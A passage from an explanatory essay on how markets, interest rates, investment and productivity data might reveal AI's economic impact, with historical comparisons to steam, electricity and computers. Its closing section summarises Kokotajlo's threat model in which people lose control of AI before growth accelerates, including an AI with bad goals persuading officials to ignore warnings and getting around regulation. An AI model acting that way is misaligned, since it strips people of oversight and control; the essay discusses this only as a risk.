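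The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. If AI leads firms to invent new products or reorganise their work, as a general-purpose technology should, those gains would be additional. Aghion and Bunel tried to allow for them with a second method, which assumes that AI will follow the path of earlier technological revolutions and gives 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

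## What share prices and interest rates say about AI

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, investors have raised the value of AI's suppliers far more than that of the companies that use AI. According to one influential argument, long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect explosive growth, but these rates have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. Economists disagree about why.

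### What suppliers' share prices require

In October 2026, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up more than 21 percent of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, according to Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. The index weights companies by market value, so a 30 percent fall in those three stocks alone would lower it by more than 6 percent. Apple earns most of its money from phones, so the three companies' share of the index partly reflects things other than AI.

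The rise in Nvidia's share price is easier to link to AI. In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the economist Basil Halperin said the shares had gained about 1,000 percent since January 2023. Nvidia's sales have also risen sharply. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of the company's 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres.

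Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate how fast dividends must grow to justify the price of the whole stock market. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06 percent. In the simple share-price formula, expected dividend growth equals the return investors require minus the dividend yield. They put the required return at about 8 percent after inflation, based on 2.7 percent from 30-year inflation-protected government bonds plus 5 percent for the risk of owning shares. The formula then gives expected dividend growth of about 7 percent a year after inflation, continuing forever.

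Dividends cannot grow that fast for long in an economy that grows 2.5 percent a year. After thirty years they would be 7.6 times as large and the economy only 2.1 times as large, so their share of national income would have more than tripled. Either investors expect much faster economic growth, as Wachter and Wachter suppose, or 8 percent is too high. If investors wanted only 3 percent for the risk of owning shares, the implied growth would be about 4.6 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even if total profits stay flat.

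### Who keeps the gain

The same gain in productivity can bring profits, and so higher share prices, to different companies. Imagine that AI saves each insurance company $10 million a year and costs $3 million to provide, so the real gain is $7 million per insurer. Competition decides who gets it:

| | Price of AI | Supplier's profit | Insurer's extra profit | Policyholders' saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
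| One AI supplier | $9m | $6m | $1m | 0 |
| Many suppliers, insurers compete weakly | $3m | 0 | $7m | 0 |
| Many suppliers, insurers compete hard | $3m | 0 | 0 | $7m |

Productivity rises equally in all three cases, but the shares that rise would be mainly the supplier's in one, insurers' in another, and neither in the last. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* likewise argues that AI could greatly raise productivity "and yet fail to generate profits". Supplier shares can also rise years before insurers save anything, if investors expect one supplier to win the market and be able to charge $9 million.

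Investors had to reconsider that expectation in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that anyone could download. Shares in AI providers and their hardware suppliers fell, while analysts raised their forecasts for companies whose work AI could do.

### The companies that use AI

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how investors judged AI's value to the companies that use it. They scored each company by its workforce's exposure to AI. Companies with many programmers score high, above those with many health-care workers. They tracked a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth.

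The portfolio gained about 5 percent in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, or 0.44 percent a day according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024). Exposed companies that owned more data gained more. The effect of exposure was distinct from the benefit of selling AI products, so the gain did not just reflect a rise in suppliers' shares.

A 5 percent gain requires only a small cut in a company's costs. A company that makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales can raise its profits 5 percent by saving half a cent per dollar. Finance chiefs' answers on revenue and headcount implied a gain of roughly that size for 2025.

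The gain also reflected investors' expectations, because hardly any company had put ChatGPT to work by mid-December 2022. In a talk for the Atlanta Fed (2026), Schubert treats exposure, adoption and economic value as separate things to measure. The portfolio captures only the value that investors expected from exposure. Other news could also have moved technology shares in a period as short as two weeks.

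### Testing for a bubble

To show that a share price is detached from fundamentals, researchers would need to know what profits investors expect. They can't observe those expectations, so they look for indirect signs.

One common method, the GSADF test, looks for explosive phases in a share price. In such a phase, a high price makes a further rise more likely, which it normally does not, so the price climbs by larger and larger amounts. The test checks every stretch of the data above a minimum length and reports the strongest case.

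*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applies the test to seven large technology companies. The signal is strongest for Nvidia, which scored 4.155, above the 2.657 needed for significance at the 1 percent level. Nvidia's explosive episodes began in January 2024 and continued until the data ended in early 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla passed a weaker threshold, while Amazon, Meta and Apple did not. Some of the positive results have little to do with AI, since Tesla's explosive phase came in 2020–21 and Microsoft's began almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

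*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) uses a similar test that allows for changes in how much share prices fluctuate. It dates Nvidia's bubble to between November 2023 and September 2024. It also finds episodes at TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, and at the memory maker Micron that began in September and October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended.

Neither test can distinguish an unjustified price from a justified one that rises quickly because profits are accelerating. Micron's shares rose sharply as memory ran short, and a shortage raises a memory maker's profits. It is unclear how long investors should expect those profits to last.

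Valuations are a more direct warning. The Economic Policy Institute puts the market's price-to-earnings ratio at about 40, which is higher than in 1929 and lower only than in the internet boom. But technology shares had not outperformed other shares by as much as in 2000, and companies were paying for most of their AI investment out of profits. Suppliers have since borrowed more to build data centres, so the second point is less reassuring than it was.

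Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas. They think the largest listed suppliers have strong support from revenue and profit margins. They see more danger in the valuations of private AI laboratories, in software companies with thin profits and in speculative data-centre projects. The distinction is sensible, but the safer companies depend partly on the riskier ones. Nvidia earns some of its revenue from laboratories that need investors' money to buy chips, so a collapse in the laboratories' valuations would reduce Nvidia's sales.

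Robin Greenwood and colleagues found that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely without necessarily lowering the average return. An investor who correctly sees a greater risk of a crash therefore cannot be sure that selling is the better choice.

If the price-earnings ratio fell from 40 to 30 because share prices dropped, American households would lose about $10 trillion of their $40 trillion in shares. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that consumption would then fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP, because people typically cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. That would slow the economy considerably but probably not cause a recession by itself.

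An overvalued boom can also leave lasting gains. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, investors overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise, and companies build more. AI moves income towards the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer, and this eventually lowers interest rates enough to support the larger stock of equipment. If the correction comes late enough, the economy keeps that equipment and workers earn higher wages, though investors bear the loss. If it comes early, the economy returns to where it began.

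British railways were an overpriced investment that stayed useful for decades. AI equipment may not last as long. Wachter and Wachter assume it loses a quarter of its value each year, so after five years without replacement, less than a quarter of that value would remain.

### The interest-rate argument

Government bond yields are one place to look for AI's effect on the whole economy. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either expectation would therefore raise interest rates, but share prices are harder to interpret because helpful AI might raise them and catastrophic AI would wipe them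 out.

The standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

real interest rate = impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth in consumption per person).

Impatience is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later. Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, risk aversion of 1 and expected growth of 1.5 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + (1 × 1.5) = 2.5 percent, close to the 2.7 percent that 30-year inflation-protected bonds paid in May 2026. If everyone expected growth of 10 percent, the rate would be 11 percent. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point, as extra impatience would.

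Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, and Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), their later paper, formalizes this argument. They also found that real rates tend to be higher in countries where growth is faster or people expect it to be.

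Low interest rates are stronger evidence against confident forecasts of explosive growth than against cautious ones. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years yields 2.5 percent and costs $47 today if investors are sure that growth will stay at 1.5 percent. If they are sure that growth will jump to 10 percent after ten years, it yields 8.2 percent and costs $9. Investors who give the jump a one-in-ten chance will pay about $43, which is a yield of only 2.8 percent. A fifty-fifty chance would raise the yield to a little over 4 percent. Low rates in 2023 therefore showed that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but investors could still have seen a small chance of it.

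Investors may also be slow to correct a mistake. Someone who expects rates to jump in fifteen years has to hold a losing position until then, as Halperin explains on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Rates also change for reasons other than AI. They were negative in 2020–21 and rose by two or three percentage points over the next four years. Halperin thinks this was probably because central banks were fighting inflation.

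Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expect only more of what they already own, future money will be worth less to them. If AI brings things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them, and rates could stay low.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

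*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields change when news about AI arrives. A bond's yield falls when investors pay more for the bond. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields on long-term government bonds fell around the AI model releases, by more than 0.10 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so a change in expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

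Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

They used two tests to rule out chance. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and counts how often they produce an equally large change in yields. The time-shift test keeps the real dates but slides the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This table gives the resulting probabilities, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The windows run for 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release:

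| | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Small numbers are evidence of a real link, and the link is strong only for releases that brought forecasts forward. In the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when a release brought the forecast forward by more. The correlation was 0.59 for 20-year bonds, but it disappeared in the longer window.

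Leaving out any single release date made little difference to the result, including the date in March 2023 when two models came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain sets of two or three dates made the fall statistically insignificant but did not reverse it. The fall at long maturities also remained after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

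The total effect is harder to believe. The estimates for all 30 releases add up to a fall of about 3 percentage points in long-term real rates, but Halperin said in 2025 that 30-year real rates had risen by about one point since January 2023. Either the falls partly reversed later, or other forces pushed rates up by about four points. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, when the longer windows overlap so much that few ordinary days remain for comparison. The link between releases and yields is fairly well supported, but estimates of its size and duration are not.

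### Why yields might have fallen

An extended Ramsey formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming risk aversion of 2. Alternatively, it could have lowered the yearly chance of an event after which money stops mattering, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 percentage points. Changes in uncertainty about growth explained very little.

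Both readings are strange, because the falls came with news that AI was advancing faster. On one reading, expected growth would have dropped by about 1.5 percentage points over 30 releases, which is most of normal growth in consumption per person. On the other, the yearly chance of an extreme event would have dropped by 2.9 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.9 percent or more. A yearly chance of 2.9 percent adds up to nearly 60 percent over 30 years, and investors who believed that would not have accepted the low rates of January 2023. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

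AI's gains may instead go to people who do not set bond prices. If shareholders capture the gains while other savers fear for their wages, those savers buy bonds for safety. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent.

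A related explanation is that AI enriches people who save much of what they gain, which increases demand for safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi credit this idea to Caballero, but in the July 2026 version of Caballero's model, interest rates rise during the investment boom and fall only in the long run. The model is therefore a poor fit for the falling yields of 2022–25.

If AI releases were making shareholders richer, share prices should also have moved. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price, but share prices vary so much that a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

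Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that AI makes American government debt safer, because faster growth would raise tax revenue. If so, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. The gap between company and government bond yields should also have widened around good news about AI, but it did not.

None of these explanations directly accounts for why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases were also good news, but weaker. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around the releases that pushed the other forecast back, compared with 1.3 points around the rest.

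### Working back from capital spending

Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from what AI's suppliers spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment wearing out at 25 percent a year, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter put the companies' spending over 2024–27 at $2,452 billion, based partly on company forecasts and their own estimates. That is enough to replace worn-out equipment and raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times its old size.

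In Wachter and Wachter's model, a company's best stock of equipment is proportional to its productivity, so the spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has also risen 2.7-fold. Because the sector was only about 3 percent of the economy, this adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. They then allow a 50 percent chance of another such jump in each of two years. One more jump would raise the total GDP gain to about 20 percent, and two would raise it to 58 percent.

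This method assumes that the spending is wise, so it cannot show that it is. Applied to telecom companies in 1999, it would have predicted a productivity boom from their mistaken traffic forecasts. Wachter and Wachter mention that episode and accept that their estimate could be too high if there is a bubble, or a race that each company expects to win. To allow for a race, they repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the required jumps ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle. This adjustment does not allow for companies being wrong about the technology itself.

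Their estimate for interest rates depends less on the exact size of the boom. With risk aversion of 3, the safe rate rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, even if AI comes to dominate the economy. Higher expected growth pushes the rate up, but uncertainty about whether the booms will arrive makes people save more, which pushes it back down. With risk aversion of 1, the rate rises by about two percentage points.

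Government bond yields might rise even less. If AI added two percentage points a year to growth, American government debt after thirty years would be about 45 percent smaller relative to GDP than without AI. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the lower risk of default could reduce yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which would cancel much of a half-point rise.

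## The order of the signals compared across the four technologies

The signals came in a different order for each technology. British railway shares rose before the building boom and well before the productivity gains, while American electrical shares boomed only after factory productivity had been growing fast for several years. Computer makers' productivity grew rapidly for more than twenty years before national productivity improved. With AI, share prices rose first and investment followed about a year and a half later, and it is still hard to tell whether productivity has risen.

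The table shows when each signal clearly moved. It leaves out earlier movements that were small or that economists still dispute, such as the fall in gas shares in 1878 and the stock-market slump of the 1970s.

| | Steam and railways (Britain) | Electric power (US) | Computers (US) | AI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 1843–45 | 1928–29 | 1996–2000 | From late 2022 |
| Investment | 1844–47 (railways) | 1899–1929 (factory motors) | From the late 1960s, with a surge in 1995–2000 | From mid-2024 |
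| Supplier productivity | No direct record; engine costs fell from about 1840 | Power stations by 1902; equipment makers uncertain | By 1972 | Uncertain |
| User productivity | After 1850 (railways) | From 1919 | From 1995 per hour, from 2000 for TFP | Uncertain |
| National productivity | After 1850 | From 1919 | From 1995 | From 2022, but AI did not start it |

In both completed American cases, national productivity growth slowed before it sped up. Edquist and Henrekson estimate that TFP in private business outside farming grew 2.2 percent a year in 1889–1901, when factories had few electric motors, so the surge of the 1920s only brought national growth back to about its earlier rate. Jovanovic and Rousseau expect a slowdown when a general-purpose technology arrives, because firms lose output while they learn to use it. But they date the start of the second slowdown to more than a decade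 before Intel's first microprocessor, so the microprocessor cannot have started it. Productivity growth has not slowed so far with AI, though unrelated growth could be hiding a slowdown.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also compare interest rates. Real rates on short-term company debt were about the same in the electricity and computer eras, and about three percentage points higher than in the forty years between them. That fits the theory that people borrow more when they expect to be richer. But those forty years include the Depression and the Second World War, when government borrowing policy held rates down, so the comparison is weak evidence about technology.

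### How long productivity took to respond

Edquist and Henrekson conclude that productivity growth took about 140 years to respond to steam and 40 to 50 years to respond to electricity and computers. The figure for steam counts from Newcomen's engine. Other start dates are just as reasonable, and they change all three lags:

| | Early start date | Middle start date | Late start date |
|---|---|---|---|
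| Steam (response about 1850) | Newcomen's engine, 1712: 140 years | Watt's patent, 1769: 80 years | High-pressure engines: 20 to 40 years |
| Electricity (response 1919) | Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction, 1831: 88 years | Edison's first sales of power, 1882: 37 years | Niagara Falls power station, 1894: 25 years |
| Computers (response 1995) | Transistor, 1947: 48 years | Intel's first microprocessor, 1971: 24 years | Affordable personal computers, mid-1980s: 10 years |

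The usual starting dates are inconsistent. Newcomen's engine was a finished product that mine owners could buy, whereas the transistor was a laboratory invention that engineers still had to build into a useful computer. If electricity were also dated from the laboratory, it would start with Faraday, and its lag would be longer than the lag from Watt's engine.

Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electricity era in 1894, when electric motors supplied about 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, and the computer era in 1971, when information technology reached about 1 percent of the median industry's capital. Measured from those dates, the productivity lag is 25 years for electricity and 24 for computers. A rough version of this 1 percent rule gives a similar lag for steam, since steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital in 1830, some twenty years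 before steam's main effect on national productivity.

This regularity partly results from the rule itself. A technology cannot do much for national productivity until many firms use it, so counting from the start of adoption leaves out the long and irregular wait before adoption. The rule also compares different things, since 1 percent of horsepower is much less equipment than 1 percent of all capital. The later technology did not spread faster, either. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that electricity adoption stopped accelerating around 1905, eleven years after their start date, while information technology adoption kept accelerating until about 1997.

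AI's age also depends on the starting point. It is about four years old counting from ChatGPT, but researchers built the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s, and counting from then, AI has already taken longer than computers did counting from the transistor.

### Why suppliers clearly led only for computers

Edquist and Henrekson find that supplier industries had the fastest productivity growth only in the computer era. They offer two explanations. Statisticians use quality-adjusted price indexes for computers but had none for steam engines or electric motors, so the earlier suppliers' gains may be missing from the records. Or the earlier technologies may have improved more slowly, since nothing in their history matches Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

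Swedish data give some support to the first explanation. The real price of motors from one Swedish maker, Luth & Rosén, more than halved between 1919 and 1929, even without adjusting for quality. Quality-adjusted output per worker in Swedish electrical machinery grew slightly faster in the 1920s than output per worker in Swedish chemicals, the fastest-growing industry in Edquist and Henrekson's table, although the two figures measure output differently. Suppliers may therefore have led in the electricity era too, at least in Sweden.

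But better price indexes would not show the earlier suppliers' prices falling as fast as computer prices. The price of electricity needs almost no quality adjustment, because a kilowatt-hour did the same work in 1903 as in 2000. Relative to consumer prices, it fell by a factor of about ten over that period, or roughly 2 percent a year. The cost of a horsepower from a steam engine also fell about 2 percent a year between 1830 and 1910. Jovanovic and Rousseau's index of computer prices fell by a factor of 10,000 between 1960 and 1999, or about 21 percent a year. Electric motors also improved, but even the quality-adjusted Swedish index of their prices fell only 4.8 percent a year relative to other goods in the 1920s.

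The computer makers' lead was therefore mostly real, and other suppliers may not repeat it.

### How soon each level can reveal a change

A lasting change in growth is easy to see only if it is large compared with the usual ups and downs. Suppose economists know the old average growth rate and want the new average to stand two standard errors above it, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The number of years or quarters they need is

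(2 × usual variation ÷ lasting rise)².

The usual variation here is the standard deviation, which measures how far growth in a typical year or quarter is from the average. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, put it at nearly 4 percentage points for quarterly American labour productivity growth since 1947, at annual rates. The other variations in this table are invented:

| | Usual variation | Lasting rise | Time needed |
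|---|---|---|---|
| National labour productivity | 4 points a quarter | 0.5 points | 64 years |
| | | 1.4 points, as in the 1990s | 8 years |
| | | 3 points | 2 years |
| National TFP (invented) | 1.5 points a year | 0.5 points | 36 years |
| | | 3 points | 1 year |
| One user industry (invented) | 3 points a year | 0.7 points | 73 years |
| Average of 20 user industries (invented) | 0.67 points a year | 0.7 points | 4 years |
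| One supplier industry (invented) | 6 points a year | 20 points | under 1 year |

The rule is approximate. It gives the point at which a real change has an even chance of crossing the threshold, so the wait can be much longer. It also treats each quarter's variation as independent of the others. Measurement errors tend to reverse in the next quarter, which shortens the true wait, but booms and recessions last for many quarters, which lengthens it. The figure for twenty user industries assumes that their ups and downs are unrelated and mostly cancel out, but a recession hits many industries at once, so the real wait would be longer.

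American labour productivity growth has risen by 0.7 to 1 percentage point since 2022. By this rule, economists would need 16 to 33 years to be sure of a change that small. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) calls the current trend of 2.5 percent a year the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005, but the increase could still be mostly due to chance.

Supplier industries give the earliest signal, but it can be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. After the computer makers' boom, gains elsewhere took a long time to appear.

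Economists can improve on the simple rule by using more data. Kahn and Rich combine output per hour with real pay per hour and real consumption per hour of work. All three should follow technical progress in the long run, so a jump in only one is probably noise. Like the San Francisco Fed's model, theirs estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of fast growth. Using only the data available at the time, it would have shown a clear rise in that probability by 1998 and near certainty by 1999, within about two years of the change. Most economists were not convinced until productivity kept growing through the recession of 2001. *Tracking the New Economy*, an earlier paper by Kahn and Rich (2003), found that productivity figures alone give a later and less clear signal.

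That is much faster than eight years, but the model has advantages economists in 1997 lacked. Kahn and Rich designed it after the boom had begun. It also assigns every period one of only two growth rates, about 1.3 or 2.9 percent, so it would classify growth of 6 percent as another ordinary fast period.

The model's record since then is mixed. In 2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth. The signal disappeared after statisticians revised pay upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called it a false alarm. But the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which applies the same model to later data, dates the slowdown from early 2005, so the original signal was right.

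Data revisions have affected estimates for the AI era too. Until August 2024 the model indicated slow growth. In September statisticians raised their estimates of annual growth since 2019 by about 0.2 percentage points for productivity and 0.35 points for pay. With the revised data and one more quarter, the model's probability of fast growth was 41 percent. Foerster and Matthes (2021), in *Learning about Regime Change*, find that periods of fast and slow growth in TFP and in the efficiency of equipment production are also hard to identify as they happen.

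Share prices may not speed this up, even though investors react in days. When Kahn and Rich added the stock market to their model, its estimates became more erratic, even with hindsight. They suggest that the productivity trend may be more useful for understanding share prices than share prices are for understanding the trend.

### What lasted after each crash

Share prices and new construction collapsed after each boom, but most of the productivity gains lasted. In Britain, total factor productivity in railways grew nearly twice as fast in the twenty years after the crash as it had before.

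After 1929 the record is more mixed. TFP growth in American manufacturing halved, and some of the leading industries of the 1920s stopped improving. In transportation equipment, TFP had grown 8.1 percent a year in the 1920s but fell 0.4 percent a year in 1929–37. Factories kept electrifying through the Depression, and the capacity of their motors running on purchased electricity rose by about a third between 1929 and 1939. Electrical machinery rose from fifteenth to seventh among the twenty manufacturing industries for TFP growth, though the economy's incomplete recovery by 1937 affects such rankings.

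American productivity growth remained fast for about four years after the internet crash and then slowed. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) puts labour productivity growth in American business at 3.22 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.33 percent in 2004–15. Firms kept their higher output per hour, but computers did not raise the growth rate permanently. A forecaster who extended the 1995–2004 trend to 2015 would have overestimated business output by about $2.9 trillion.

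AI has not yet had a crash, so it is too early to know which of its signals will last.

### The limits of four cases

Steam, electricity and computers are in the comparison because they changed the economy, so a feature they share may not predict which new technologies will do the same. Suppose that twenty new technologies each set off a boom in share prices, and that four of them later transformed the economy. A historian who studied only those four would find that a boom came first every time, even though only one boom in five had been followed by a transformation. Biotechnology shares boomed in the 1980s with no visible effect on national productivity, but nobody has compiled a full list of such failures.

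Economists don't agree on the list of successes either. Edquist and Henrekson note that another widely used definition produces such a long list of general-purpose technologies that the label means little. They consider only steam, electricity and the internal combustion engine comparable with computers, and they leave out the combustion engine, partly because there is little research on it. The comparison therefore has three completed cases and one unfinished one.

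The three cases are also not independent. Steam engines generated much of the early electricity, and computers need an electricity network. The evidence for each case comes mostly from the country with the best data, Britain for steam and the United States for the other two.

Evidence from other countries helps a little. In Finland, labour productivity growth in business rose from 1.9 percent a year in 1900–13 to 3.1 percent in 1920–38, and the share of output growth that came from electrical equipment rose from 13 to 27 percent. Swedish and American manufacturing also sped up in the 1920s. But all three countries were recovering from the First World War, and Swedish industries that added more motors did not reliably become more productive. For computers, the evidence differs between countries, since national productivity growth slowed in the European Union just as it rose in the United States.

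## Which level would show transformative AI first

Forecasters disagree about which figures would first show transformative AI. Some watch national or world output, while others watch machinery makers and power stations, or the speed of AI research. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of AI before any measure of output moved. A measure can fail by jumping without any transformative change, or by staying flat during one.

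### What would count as transformative

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. According to Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output grows about 3 percent a year, so her threshold is roughly 30 percent annual growth.

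Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At 3 percent growth, output takes about 23 years to double.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines could build and run other machines, that limit would disappear.

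AI can be transformative under one of these definitions but not another. If governments kept a very capable AI out of most workplaces, it could meet Cotra's definition while world output continued to grow 3 percent a year.

### Watching the whole economy

Annual growth of 19 percent would stand out from normal swings in national output within a few quarters. Smaller accelerations take years to confirm, as they did for past technologies. A recovery from a slump can cause a brief false alarm, since an economy that shrinks 10 percent and regains the lost ground the next year grows 11 percent. Christiano's rule avoids this by requiring output to double, but nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are nearly over.

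The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in a 2021 paper on what he called the economic singularity, a point after which growth would keep speeding up. He proposed six tests:

- capital substitutes easily for labour
- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises
- capital grows faster than output
- computers and software make up more of the capital stock
- more productivity growth escapes the official accounts

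He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps the tests on productivity growth, capital's share and computer capital, and adds indicators such as interest rates and electricity. It drops the test on substitution because timely estimates are hard to make, and the test on unrecorded productivity because no regular data exist. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise while companies build data centres that don't yet produce much, then fall once machines become highly productive.

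The lab's Transformation Tracker had these readings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
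| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, TFP and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price ends up paid to capital |

No indicator pointed against transformation, but the lab saw "no decisive evidence" for it. Output and productivity had not moved beyond their normal range.

To sort the indicators, the lab fits a straight-line trend to each one, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it. It then simulates many histories in which the trend stops in 2010. The lab counts the latest year's average as strong evidence if it is higher than in 95 percent of these histories, mild evidence if it is higher than in 80 to 95 percent, and evidence against if it falls in the lowest 20 percent.

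Because the simulated trend stops in 2010, an older trend that continues will register as evidence. If capital's share of income had risen steadily by half a percentage point a year since 1997, it would be 8 points above its 2010 level by 2026, and the tracker would probably rate that as strong evidence even if AI had had no effect. Both strong readings continue long upward trends. The lab chose this design because it considers a persistent trend informative in itself. That is reasonable for tracking automation in general, but it makes the tracker prone to false alarms about AI.

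If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would still have a one-in-five chance of reaching at least the mild category, so two or three would do so by chance. Six reached it, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the indicators are not independent, since three of the six concern software or computing equipment. The interest-rate reading is also hard to attribute to AI, because real rates rose while central banks were fighting inflation.

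### When GDP misses the change

GDP growth could also stay modest during a real transformation because of how statisticians add up different goods. Growth in real consumption is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on software, whose quantity doubles every year, and the rest on goods whose quantity grows 2 percent a year. Consumption then grows about 12 percent a year. If software becomes so cheap that it takes only 1 percent of spending, consumption grows about 3 percent, even though the quantity of software still doubles every year.

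New products can slow measured growth while making everyone better off. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, the quantity of which grows 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity grows 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before and music too, but they gradually spend most of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1 percent. If the quartets later vanished, people would have the same amount of food as if quartets had never been invented, but real GDP would be lower.

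Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are richer and whether a country is richer than it used to be, but he thinks it can mislead when comparing possible futures. If self-replicating robots arrive, he thinks prosperity could grow explosively without GDP doing so, or the reverse. His examples depend on new products growing more slowly than old ones, which may not happen, but they do show that ordinary GDP growth cannot rule out a transformation.

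### Could the danger come before the growth?

Kokotajlo's objection would apply even if GDP measured prosperity perfectly. He is concerned with the point at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss of control and any acceleration in growth, but the two would depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. He sees little reason to expect them to happen together, and he thinks the loss of control is more likely to come first.

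Speeding up the world economy means automating many jobs, so the AI must cost less than the workers it replaces. Firms also have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for most jobs, but a political faction might still pay that much to win power with it. An AI with bad goals might only need to persuade officials to ignore the few researchers warning about it. Governments could also hoard their best systems during a cold war, or regulation could keep AI out of most industries until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

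Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone watching world output would have noticed the change only long after other societies had lost most of their chance to prevent it.

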